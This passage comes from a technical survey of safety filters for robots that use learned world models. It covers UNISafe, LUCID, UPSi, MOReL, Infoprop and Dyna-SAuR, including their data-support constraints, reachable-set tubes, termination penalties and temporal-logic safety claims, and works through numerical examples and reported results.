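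This filter can react only after an error has occurred, and its guarantee is loose. Capping the radius keeps the search among plausible latent states, but it also means the guarantee must permit the error to exceed the radius more often. With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem allows this in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run, and this bound holds with only 95% probability. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can break the theorem's premise, because they produce movements that may be missing from the calibration runs.

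### Random outcomes and missed hazards

UNISafe's score deliberately excludes randomness in the system, and the filter judges an action by its expected safety, so an action that usually succeeds but sometimes ends badly can pass. Seo and Bajcsy's *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses this with a filter called LUCID. In one simulation, the steering of a Dubins car reverses at random. The training data contain both outcomes, so neither is unfamiliar. LUCID trains an opponent that picks the worst next latent state that is plausible under the world model, and computes V against that opponent. Failures fell from 11.4% to 3.8% with random steering reversals, and from 21.8% to 2.1% when a disturbance pushed the car sideways and lengthways. On a real arm, they fell from 44% to 13%.

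UNISafe treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure, whereas LUCID treats it as an implausible threat that the filter should disregard. LUCID's training penalises the opponent for choosing latent states unlike those in the data, because otherwise it could produce absurd outcomes that make every action look dangerous. This is reasonable while the robot stays in situations like those in the data. Outside them, LUCID may disregard an outcome that does happen.

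*AnySafe* (2025) extends the design by letting a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces the abrupt switch to the fallback with gradual corrections. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) finds that these filters can be unsafe when the latent state lacks a feature that safety depends on.

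Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify that last problem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They divide latent states and controls into small cells and compute the fraction of safe recorded transitions that fall into a cell also containing an unsafe one. If a cell holds nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the unsafe one. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels produced the least overlap between safe and unsafe transitions. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

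They also calibrate for missed hazards, which UNISafe's calibration does not cover and which mainly concern a user of a safety filter. They collect held-out actions that led to failure and set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most, for example, 5%. A 5% bound requires at least 19 recorded unsafe actions. It holds only if new hazards come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so this guarantee also does not cover the unrecorded collapses for which Seo and colleagues built their filter.

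## A predictive filter that keeps whole reachable sets inside the data: UPSi

UNISafe evaluates actions with a safety value that a network learned before the robot started moving. A *predictive safety filter* instead makes a new plan at every step. The plan must begin with the proposed action or one close to it, satisfy every constraint, and end in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter applies the plan's first action and keeps the rest as a fallback.

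Frauenknecht and colleagues designed UPSi (Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter) for neural-network models. The filter requires every reachable set along the plan, together with the controls applied there, to stay inside the data support.

### A way back from every step

On the cambered road, let the terminal set be [−0.5, 0.5]. The policy u = −0.6x keeps the robot in this set, because the next offset is at most 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35. Suppose the robot is at 0.5 and a learning algorithm proposes steering fully outwards, u = 0.3. The next offset could then be as large as 0.95.

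A filter that plans one step ahead has to reject the proposed command, because the robot would end outside the terminal set. The closest command the filter can accept is −0.15, which leads to an offset between 0.4 and 0.5. A filter that plans seven steps ahead can allow the proposed command. If the robot then steers back for six steps, adjusting to its measured position, its worst-case offset falls to 0.354.

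If the filter finds no new plan at a later step, the robot follows the rest of the last plan it found into the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. The ten-step planner on the integer line lacked this fallback.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) applied this scheme to learned models in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. Their controller, SafeMPC, uses a Gaussian process whose error bound grows with distance from the data. It visits informative states outside the terminal set only if a plan leads back to that set. Koller and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the system satisfies its constraints at all future steps. On a simulated pendulum, a horizon of four steps worked best. With one step the controller could barely leave the terminal set, and with five the predicted sets grew too large for it to explore well. As in Berkenkamp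 and colleagues' earlier pendulum test, the confidence intervals were narrower than the theorem requires.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presented a predictive filter that can supervise any learning algorithm. Its simplest version requires plans to stay where the model is exactly right, a constraint that anticipates UPSi's. A fuller version limits the model error that a plan may encounter. With this filter, a simple learning algorithm swung up a simulated pendulum after eight attempts without breaking its limits.

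### UPSi's planning problem

Let a be the proposed control, N the number of steps planned and T the terminal set. Let Rₙ be the reachable set n steps ahead, and Zₙ the set of all state-control pairs that could occur at that step. UPSi chooses u₀, …, u_{N−1} to

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖²

subject to Zₙ ∩ A⁺ = ∅ for n = 0, …, N − 1, and R_N ⊆ T.

Here A⁺ also includes controls beyond the actuators' limits. Frauenknecht and colleagues call the data support D the *certain set*. Each plan solves a small reach-avoid problem with T as its goal.

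X-MPSC, an earlier filter for neural ensembles, has no such boundary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) compute a series of sets for each of five networks and require all the sets to satisfy the constraints. They assume that the real system stays in or between these sets, and acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption because the networks are reliable only near data. Having to return to the terminal set keeps the system fairly close to the data, but a plan can still pass through a region where all five networks are wrong.

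### Disagreement measured against noise

As in UNISafe, each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, but UPSi scores their disagreement differently. For one state variable, let s be the standard deviation of the noise and d that of the networks' mean predictions. UPSi computes

s² / (s² + d²),

the share of the total variance that comes from randomness. This ratio is 1 if the networks agree perfectly and close to 0 if disagreement dominates. With several state variables, a matrix version gives one ratio for each, and a pair lies in D if their average is at least a threshold ξ.

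At ξ = 0.9, the disagreement can be up to a third of the noise's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 4 centimetres, a disagreement of 1 centimetre gives a ratio of 0.94 and passes. If it is 2 centimetres, the same disagreement gives 0.8 and fails. The test therefore allows larger disagreements in noisier systems, regardless of how much disagreement the task can tolerate.

Averaging can also hide a large disagreement about a single variable. The drone in the experiments has twelve state variables, and the threshold is 0.9. If the networks agree perfectly on eleven of them, the average is at least 11/12, or 0.917, however much they disagree about the twelfth. The pair passes even if the twelfth variable is the roll angle, which the filter is supposed to limit. A separate threshold for each variable would prevent this.

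### Tubes around the planned path

UPSi predicts a planned path z₀, z₁, …, z_N from a weighted average of the networks' means, in which networks that predict less noise count for more. Around each planned state it computes an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoids together form a *tube*. A feedback controller can correct deviations by applying u + K(x − z) when the state is x instead of z. Each new ellipsoid takes three operations:

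1. Move the old ellipsoid forward with a linear approximation of the dynamics, including the feedback.
2. Enlarge it to cover the noise of one step, up to r standard deviations.
3. Enlarge it again by a ball of radius e to cover the error of the linear approximation.

The sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so UPSi uses a slightly larger one that contains it. In one dimension the half-widths simply add up. If F is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies a deviation, the half-width w becomes

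|F| w + r s + e.

On the cambered road without feedback, F is 1.2 and e is zero, so this is the earlier rule of multiplying by 1.2 and adding a constant.

For the general case, let p be the ellipsoid's largest half-width and q the largest feedback correction inside it. Then

e = (ℓ₁/2)(p + q)² + ℓ₂ r √(p² + q²),

where ℓ₁ limits how fast the slope of the dynamics can change and ℓ₂ how fast the noise level can change.

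Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system could reach, under these premises:

- The real noise never exceeds r standard deviations, and inside D no network understates its standard deviation.
- Inside D, the model's average prediction is right.
- The constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are known and hold for all states and controls.

The proof uses the same induction as the cambered road example, with ellipsoids in place of intervals. However, the constant in that example covered model error, whereas r s covers only randomness. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and r is 3, so the tube allows for 9 centimetres in one step. A disagreement of 1 centimetre gives a ratio of exactly 0.9 and passes. If the average prediction is also off by 1 centimetre, the real state can be 10 centimetres from the prediction, outside the tube. A generous noise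 estimate might cover this error, but the theorem doesn't require one.

The first two premises in D come from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025). On a toy problem, the paper's predictions were slightly more random than the real system and showed no substantial bias. Results on a simulated hopping robot were similar. This supports the premises for those systems. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the premise about the average would fail, but the ratio would not drop as a result.

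### If the tube leaves the certain set

At each step, the proof uses the networks' estimates only at and immediately around the planned pair (z, u). If that pair lies outside D, nothing supports the estimates of the tube's centre, linear approximation or noise level, and their errors carry over to every later ellipsoid.

If the planned pair is inside D but part of the tube is outside, the proof depends on ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ to cover that part. Suppose the planned offset on the road is 1.9 metres and the tube extends 0.3 metres to each side, so its upper end is 2.2 metres. Without steering, the road's rule gives 2.69 metres for the next upper end. If the camber steepens beyond the recorded strip, as in the earlier example, a robot at 2.2 metres could move to 3.52 metres. A correct ℓ₁ would have widened the tube enough, but an engineer who estimated ℓ₁ from the recordings would have found no change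 in slope.

Keeping the whole tube in D means the filter does not rely on behaviour outside the data. It also ensures that the robot is in a supported state when the filter has to plan again.

To enforce this, UPSi requires a margin around each planned pair. Every pair in the tube lies within √(p² + q²) of the planned one. The q term accounts for feedback corrections, which Knuth and colleagues' first planner did not check against the data. But UPSi multiplies this distance by ℓ₃, a limit on how fast the certainty ratio can change, so the margin is too small whenever ℓ₃ is below 1.

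For example, let the threshold be 0.9, the ratio at the planned pair 0.91, ℓ₃ = 0.1 and the distance to the edge of the tube 1. The required margin is then 0.1. At a distance of 0.1 from the planned pair, the ratio is still at least 0.90, so the plan passes, but at the edge of the tube it can be as low as 0.81. Setting the margin to the full distance √(p² + q²) would repair the condition, as would requiring the planned pair's ratio to be at least ξ + ℓ₃√(p² + q²), which is 1.0 here.

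### From N steps to no time limit

The tube theorem covers N steps. A robustly forward-invariant terminal set extends the claim to all later steps, as with the goal strip on the cambered road. If the filter finds a new plan before the system reaches that set, the same argument applies to the new plan. Koller and colleagues use this argument, which does not require the filter to find a new plan at every step.

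Frauenknecht and colleagues prove the stronger claim that a new plan always exists. The filter can drop the first control, correct the others for the measured state and append one step of the terminal controller. This needs further premises:

- The terminal controller keeps the whole tube inside T and its width below a fixed limit.
- A tube that restarts from the measured state is never wider than the corresponding part of the old tube.
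- Retraining the networks never removes a pair from D.

None of these is guaranteed. The new path may pass through noisier states, and new data can make the networks' predictions diverge where they used to agree. The appended step must also lie in D. The UPSi paper assumes this for the first terminal set but not explicitly for later ones.

The terminal set T can grow as the system gathers data. If a plan leads safely from some state into T, that state can join T, because the system can follow the plan and then use the old terminal controller. After each episode, UPSi's theoretical version adds the tubes of all successful plans to T.

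On the road, the states that can return to [−0.5, 0.5] within seven steps form an interval that extends about 1.04 metres on each side. Another round of seven steps extends it to 1.19 metres. The interval cannot exceed the limit of 1.25 metres found earlier.

In practice, UPSi stores the starting points of successful plans, removes outliers and encloses the rest in a convex shape, which can include states from which no plan leads back. The paper describes this as trading rigour for less restricted exploration, and says that users must check by hand whether the shape is conservative enough.

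### Checking the tube on a cartpole

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube on a simulated *cartpole*, a cart that balances a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 runs and computed a tube from one starting state, with planned controls of zero and a feedback controller. They then simulated the real system 100,000 times, and the tube consistently contained the simulated states.

In the test, the noise bound, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ were known, and there was enough data for a very accurate model. The test therefore shows that the tube works when its assumptions hold, but not whether the certain set can be used to identify where they hold.

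### What the learning experiments left out

The main experiments put UPSi in charge of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, MBPO, which trains a policy partly on short runs simulated by the model. A pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden sector. A cart had to move one metre without tilting its pole more than 24 degrees, and a drone had to climb half a metre while keeping roll and pitch within 10 degrees. For these runs, the researchers simplified the filter in ways that remove the formal guarantee:

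- **No feedback controller.** The tube theorem allows this, but the tube around an unstable system such as the pole then widens at every step. It cannot stay below a fixed width, as the proof for unlimited time requires.
- **Naive tubes.** These add the variances of successive steps instead of the half-widths, and ignore the error of the linear approximation. If deviations neither grow nor shrink on their own, nine steps of noise widen a naive tube to three times its one-step width. The worst case is nine times.
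- **No certainty margin.** Only the planned pair has to lie in D, so the rest of the tube can leave it. The researchers found that a strict threshold could compensate.
- **Soft constraints.** The filter may break a constraint, including the certainty constraint, at the cost of a large penalty.

The fallback is also weaker. After the filter fails to find a plan for N − 1 steps in a row, it applies the learning algorithm's action unchanged, because the initial controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

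Some guarantees can still be proved with soft constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints that always has a solution and provably guides the system back towards states where the original filter works.

The tubes also allowed for different amounts of noise. For the drone, r was about 3.2, so even with a correct model and Gaussian noise, all twelve variables would lie inside the ellipsoid together only 40% of the time. But the chance of crossing the roll limit at a given step is below one in a thousand, even if the plan uses up its whole margin. For the pendulum, r was about 1.55, and a plan that uses up its whole margin has about a 6% chance of crossing a given limit at each step.

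### Results over eight seeds

The researchers trained every method with eight random seeds. UPSi earned about as much reward as MBPO without a filter and broke fewer constraints than X-MPSC, with larger improvements on the cartpole and the drone. Ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest value across seeds.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
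| Training steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Seconds per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10–26 |
| Seconds per plan, X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.05 | 4.7–37 |

Frauenknecht and colleagues think X-MPSC did worse because nothing stops it from exploiting model errors, which matters more in systems with many state variables. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certainty constraint. The filters also use different tubes and solvers, and the researchers tuned UPSi themselves but used published settings for X-MPSC.

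UPSi changed most of the drone's actions, though a changed action may differ only slightly from the proposed one. Speed is a more serious problem. UPSi can update the pendulum's control up to 25 times a second, but it needs at least ten seconds to plan a single action for the drone. That is too slow for a real drone in flight, though a simulation can pause while UPSi plans.

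## Ending the episode when the model becomes uncertain: from MOReL to Dyna-SAuR

UPSi checks plans while the system is running. A learned model can also be used beforehand to simulate many thousands of runs, from which a policy learns by trial and error. Eventually one of these runs will leave the data support. The training program should then end the run, because later predictions would be guesses, and it needs a rule for scoring runs that end this way.

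### What the end of a run is worth

In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a reward at every step, and training looks for the policy with the highest total. Suppose the robot crossing the room loses one point per step until it reaches its charging dock. It can go round on the carpet, which takes eight steps, or cut across the polished floor, where the simulated run leaves the data after two steps. The better choice depends on the scoring rule:

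| When the run leaves the data | Carpet | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| It ends, and nothing more counts | −8 | −2 |
| It ends, and an estimate of the remaining steps counts | −8 | −5 |
| It ends with a penalty of 20 | −8 | −22 |

Under the first rule, the robot loses the fewest points by leaving the data, which stops further losses. The second rule adds a network's estimate, here that the dock is three steps further on, but that estimate is for floor that isn't in the data. Only the penalty makes the robot choose the carpet.

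*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for the first two endings. *Termination* sets all later rewards to zero, while *truncation* still counts the estimated value of continuing. Termination deters a policy only if the later rewards would have totalled more than zero. If the robot earned a point for every step it stayed upright, ending the run early would lose it all the later points, even without a penalty.

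A penalty is also weaker than a prohibition. Suppose the shortcut reaches the dock in four steps nine times out of ten, and otherwise leaves the data after two. With a penalty of 20, its average score is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−22) = −5.8, which is still higher than the carpet's score. The carpet scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 42.

### MOReL's HALT state

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything on the real system. *MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, brought the penalty for leaving the data into this field. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls *MOReL* the canonical method of its kind. Older algorithms also divided states into known and unknown, but not to keep a policy away from the unknown ones.

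In MOReL, a detector labels a state-control pair as known if the model's predicted distribution of the next state is guaranteed to be within α of the real one in *total variation*. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT. No control leads out of HALT, and the policy loses κ points at every step there.

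The theory sets κ to R, the largest reward or loss possible in one step. Later rewards count less, by a factor γ per step, so an endless stay in HALT is worth −R/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100. No real run can score lower, so sending a run to HALT never makes a policy look better than it is. Inside the known region, a simulated and a real run can be matched so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − α at each step. From these two facts Kidambi and colleagues derive a lower bound that holds for every policy:

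real value ≥ simulated value − 2R d/(1 − γ) − 2γR α/(1 − γ)²,

where d is the total variation between the real and estimated distributions of starting states. A planner can therefore search freely among policies, because a high simulated value cannot come from an error in an unknown region.

The allowance for α is large. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and an exactly known starting distribution, it equals 19,800α. All values lie between −100 and 100, so α = 0.01 gives an allowance of 198 and the bound is almost uninformative. An allowance of about 2 requires α = 0.0001.

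HALT can also make a good policy look bad. If a policy first enters the unknown region after T steps, its estimated value may drop by up to 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ), which is 73 points for T = 100. Kidambi and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable and that, in the worst case, no method that learns from the same recordings can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

The bound depends on the detector's guarantee, which the practical version of MOReL lacks. It trains four networks and labels a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. If the networks share an error, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the detector would label a pair as known even where α is large. The bound also concerns average reward, so it limits crashes only to the extent that the reward penalizes them.

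One experiment tested the effect of the threshold on a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop forward. Runs that left the known region ended with no penalty. Each threshold was a multiple of the largest disagreement found in the recordings.

| Threshold | Value in the model | Value in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
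| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The model's value stayed below the real one for thresholds up to 1, as the theorem would require of a valid detector. It exceeded the real value with a looser threshold, and was 30% higher than what the robot achieved when there was no detector. The strictest threshold gave the worst policy of all, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to episodes ending abruptly and making optimisation difficult.

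They found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered in their tasks, provided it was not a bonus. Most of the reward in those tasks is for moving forward, so a robot whose episode ends early already loses its later rewards. The robot that loses a point per step has no such incentive to keep the episode going. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a halt state with a reward of zero, so whether it deters departure also depends on the sign of the other rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's hard split of pairs into known and unknown with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward instead.

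### Cutting runs short without a penalty

Ni and colleagues argue that when the data are mediocre, penalties for uncertainty can keep a policy from finding anything better. In their example with two slot machines, the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time, and an ensemble disagrees about ten times as much about the second. With a big enough penalty, the policy always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time. A policy trained without the penalty, on many possible versions of the second machine, tries that machine briefly and then settles on the better of the two, so it loses a little if the second is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

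This argument assumes that a bad trial does little harm. That is true for slot machines and simulated robots, but a physical robot that tries the polished floor at the top of the stairs could fall before it can switch to the carpet.

Ni and colleagues still use uncertainty to decide where to truncate a simulated run, and they use the estimated value of the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed. Such estimates tend to be too optimistic, but a longer run reduces their weight, because the estimate after H steps is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. Their simulated runs typically lasted 64 to 512 steps, and the method performed about as well as leading methods with penalties over 33 data sets.

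The same kind of cut-off has other uses. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's disagreement test to truncate the runs a planner simulates. Without the test, the planner did worse on a simulated reaching task than the policy it was meant to improve. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a cut-off while training the world model itself, so only the steps before the cut affect training.

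All these tests look at the uncertainty of the current step, but many small errors can also make a run unreliable. Infoprop, which Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced a year before UPSi, tracks how they accumulate. At each step, it estimates how precisely the simulated next state determines where the real system would have gone with the same random noise. The simulated state determines this exactly if the networks agree, but any disagreement leaves some uncertainty, which Infoprop measures in bits, as an *entropy*, and adds up along the run.

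A simulated run ends when either of two limits is exceeded:

- The doubt at a single step may not exceed the 99th percentile of the values for the recorded transitions.
- The accumulated doubt may not exceed 100 times the 1st percentile, so a run of very precise predictions can last about 100 steps and a less precise one ends sooner.

Infoprop applies both limits to each state variable separately, so low uncertainty in some variables cannot offset high uncertainty in another, as it can in UPSi's test. On the simulated hopper, Infoprop's runs of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution of states, while MBPO's 11-step runs in the same comparison gave widely scattered results. Policies trained on Infoprop's runs were at least as good as its predecessor's on several tasks, although training was unstable on a simulated humanoid.

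A run that reaches either limit ends without a penalty, so nothing discourages the policy from approaching the edge of the training data. This helps a learner that keeps practising on the real system and can tolerate falls, because each visit to an unfamiliar region adds data there.

### Dyna-SAuR's certain safe set

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, presents Dyna-SAuR, a method for learners that must not fall. Dyna-SAuR trains a safety filter in simulation, then lets a second policy practise on the real system under the filter's supervision. It takes its model and both stopping limits from Infoprop but scores the limits differently. Exceeding the single-step limit counts as a failure, like a collision, while reaching the accumulated limit only truncates the run.

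This division makes sense because high single-step uncertainty is tied to a particular state and control, so it will still be there when the real system reaches that state. Accumulated uncertainty comes from the simulation, and the real system removes it by measuring its state.

The data support D consists of the pairs whose single-step doubt is within the limit. The *certain safe set* contains the pairs in D whose state is also safe, so it is everything outside the augmented unsafe set A⁺. As with the robot moving at full speed towards a wall, some of these pairs make a later failure unavoidable. Eisele and colleagues therefore define a *finite-horizon viability kernel*:

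V is the set of states x from which some policy keeps the model in the certain safe set for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

The filter should let through any control that keeps the system in V. At each state it cuts the space of controls along a flat surface and permits one side:

w · a ≥ b,

where a is the control, scaled so that each component lies between −1 and 1. If the proposed control is on the wrong side, the filter applies the nearest permitted one.

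A network chooses the cut by outputting a vector v of length between 0 and 1. The direction of v gives w = v/‖v‖, and its length gives b = (2‖v‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. For a cart with one control, v = 0.75 permits only pushes to the right of at least 0.5, and v = 0.25 permits everything except pushes to the left stronger than 0.5. Each vector gives a different cut, with some controls on each side. An earlier method learned w and b directly, so different values could give the same cut, as when both are doubled. Eisele and colleagues tried that version in Dyna-SAuR, but it failed to learn a reliable filter.

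A single cut through the control space works better for excluding physical hazards than for excluding gaps in the data. If the recordings at some state cover only gentle pushes, between −0.2 and 0.2, no single cut can exclude strong pushes in both directions while allowing the gentle ones. The initial recordings must therefore cover a whole side of the control space at each state. Eisele and colleagues needed 30,000 recorded steps for a cart with one control and four million for a walking robot with six.

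### One point per step, and a bound on the time to failure

The filter's network receives a reward of 1 for each step in the certain safe set. A step outside the set ends the episode with a single reward of −1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is −100, which equals the discounted return from staying in MOReL's HALT state forever at a reward of −1 per step.

A run that spends T steps in the set before failing has the discounted total

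(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) − γᵀ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

This lies between −100 for an immediate failure and 100 for a run that never fails. Let Q be the average total from some state. Because γᵀ is a convex function of T, its average is at least γ raised to the average of T. Rearranging gives

average T ≥ log((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2) / log γ.

For Q = 90, the fraction is (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05, and log 0.05 / log 0.99 is about 298, so the filter keeps the simulated system in the certain safe set for at least 298 steps on average. The bound is 69 steps for Q = 0 and 527 for Q = 99.

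A high average value doesn't rule out early failures. A filter that fails immediately in one run out of twenty and never fails in the others also has a value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. The value does limit how many runs can fail early. With Q = 90, the average of γᵀ is 0.05, and γᵀ is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 in every run that fails within 100 steps, so at most 14% of runs can fail that early. By the same argument, guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of runs fail within 500 steps would require a value of at least 99.987, and a network's estimate of Q is unlikely to be that precise.

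In density models, the discount weakened a guarantee meant to hold forever. Here, Eisele and colleagues use it to set the horizon T, which is 100 steps on average for γ = 0.99. On the cart, discounts of 0.98 and 0.995 gave similar results.

They make no claim about an infinite horizon because they assume unbounded noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a disturbance of any size is possible. If the chance of leaving the set is one in 100,000 at every step, the system stays inside for 100 steps with probability 99.9%, but it will almost certainly leave within a million. Frauenknecht and colleagues avoided this problem in UPSi by assuming bounded noise and an invariant terminal set. The kernel V need not be invariant, so a state in it can be safe for T steps but unable to avoid failure afterwards, as in the integer-line example.

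### How the certain set grows

Dyna-SAuR repeats three stages:

1. It fits seven networks to all the recordings so far.
2. It trains a new filter entirely in simulation, until the average length of the test runs stops improving.
3. It trains a new control policy, which practises on the real system for 40,000 steps under the filter's supervision. The recordings go into the next model.

Many of the simulated runs in the second stage start shortly before an earlier simulated failure (10 to 50 steps for the cart), when the filter still has a chance to prevent it. Others start from runs that earned the control policy a high reward, because an overly strict filter would do the most harm there. Training also applies a small penalty for restrictive cuts.

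If the filter works, the new recordings lie inside the old certain set. They can still enlarge it by adding data near the edge, where data were sparse, because networks that agree at the edge will often agree slightly beyond it. A larger set permits more controls, which take the system further out in the next round. This growth isn't guaranteed, because the single-step limit is a percentile of the networks' uncertainty on the current recordings, so it also falls when the networks become more certain everywhere.

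### Cartpole and walker

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with ten random seeds each. A cart had to carry an upright pole to position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, without tilting the pole more than 24 degrees. A two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward while keeping its height and the angle of its torso within limits. Staying within the height limit requires planning ahead, because no control can prevent a violation once the walker has jumped too high.

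The Dyna-SAuR paper compares its method with three others. PPO-Lagrangian limits failures only on average, DH-RL learns a filter by interacting with the system itself, and Infoprop-Dyna has no protection against failure.

On the cart, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed throughout training. On both the cart and the walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any other method. It earned the highest reward of the three safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both systems.

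The failure counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial recordings, which was done without safety constraints. The comparison is fair because the other methods received an equivalent head start, but someone using Dyna-SAuR on a real walker would first need four million steps of recorded data from another source.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of treating uncertainty as failure. Infoprop-Dyna uses the same kind of model and ends uncertain runs without a penalty, but it also ignores known hazards. Eisele and colleagues removed several parts of their method one at a time, including the choice of starting states and the penalty for restrictive cuts, but never the certainty condition. Seo and colleagues did compare UNISafe with and without its uncertainty term, and the term reduced failures.

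The certain set grew a great deal on the cart, whose initial recordings were far from the goal, and the reward rose with it. The set grew less on the walker, and the reward levelled off. Eisele and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding the set in systems with many state variables as a limitation.

### Is the model accurate inside the certain set?

MOReL's theorem assumes that the model is accurate wherever the detector classifies it as accurate. Eisele and colleagues likewise state that their filter's safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain set. They tested this dependence on the cart, using the first five models from one training run.

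They laid a grid of 81 by 81 states over the cart's position and velocity, with the pole upright and at rest. A second grid covered the pole's angle and angular velocity, with the cart at rest in the centre. In every state they applied the same 32 random controls to the simulator and to the model, for about 420,000 comparisons per model. Every tested state-control pair in the certain set had a prediction error below 0.01. The region with errors below 0.01 was considerably larger than the certain set, so the filter also blocked many controls whose outcome the model predicted well.

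This is more direct evidence than most methods in this field offer, because it measures accuracy where the filter relies on it. But each grid varies only two of the four state variables and fixes the others at zero, so neither includes states where the cart is moving fast while the pole is tilting. Eisele and colleagues did not report the same test for the walker. The test also needs a simulator that can be set to any state, so it cannot be run on a real robot.

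Even an error below 0.01 can matter over many steps, as on the cambered road. Dyna-SAuR does not subtract a margin for this error, so its filter may permit a control that is safe in the model but slightly too aggressive for the real system.

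## What these certificates promise about the real system

The safety claim behind Dyna-SAuR's filter is about the learned model, so it can be true even if the real system fails. The claims behind other methods are about the real system, though some apply only while the system stays in the region covered by its training data. These claims are easy to confuse because they often come from the same computation.

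### Three claims in temporal logic

Temporal logic can express each claim exactly. Let *safe* mean that the current state lies outside the unsafe set A, *supp* that the current state-control pair lies in the data support D, and *goal* that the system is in the goal set. In the standard definition, which Manganaris and colleagues give, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to become true at some point and φ to hold at every step before then. The weaker φ W ψ is also true if φ holds forever, even if ψ never becomes true.

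1. The *model claim*: every run of the learned dynamics g stays safe and supported until it reaches the goal, (safe ∧ supp) U goal.
2. The *while-supported claim*: the real system f is safe until it reaches the goal or leaves the data, whichever comes first, safe W (goal ∨ ¬supp).
3. The *full claim*: the real system f stays safe and supported until it reaches the goal, (safe ∧ supp) U goal.

For a patrol robot with no goal, the model claim and the full claim both become □(safe ∧ supp), where □ means "always". The while-supported claim becomes safe W ¬supp.

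The model claim and the full claim use the same formula for different dynamics. Three premises lead from one to the other:

- **Accuracy.** The model's error is at most ε at every pair in D.
- **Margin.** The formula holds for every run in which each prediction is off by up to ε, and not only for the model's own runs.
- **Execution.** The robot starts in the set R₀ and applies the controls that the checker examined.

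The induction used for the cambered road then shows that the real run is one of the runs the checker examined. The proof also establishes that the robot stays in the region covered by its training data, so we don't need to assume it.

Each earlier example violated one of the premises. The model was inaccurate in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the road check that ignored model error had no margin, and the trolley applied unchecked controls. Without a margin, even the while-supported claim can fail. Suppose the ditch began at 1.6 metres, inside the recorded strip. Under the model alone, a robot at 1.5 metres would stay there forever, but with a constant outward error the real robot is at 1.61 metres after two steps, which is in the ditch but still within the data.

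The while-supported claim takes less work to prove than the full claim because it does not cover runs that have left D. The checker can discard the part of each computed set that lies outside D and move only the rest forward. The full claim is equivalent to the while-supported claim together with the claim that the real system satisfies supp U goal, which still needs a proof.

### How a claim can be true and worthless

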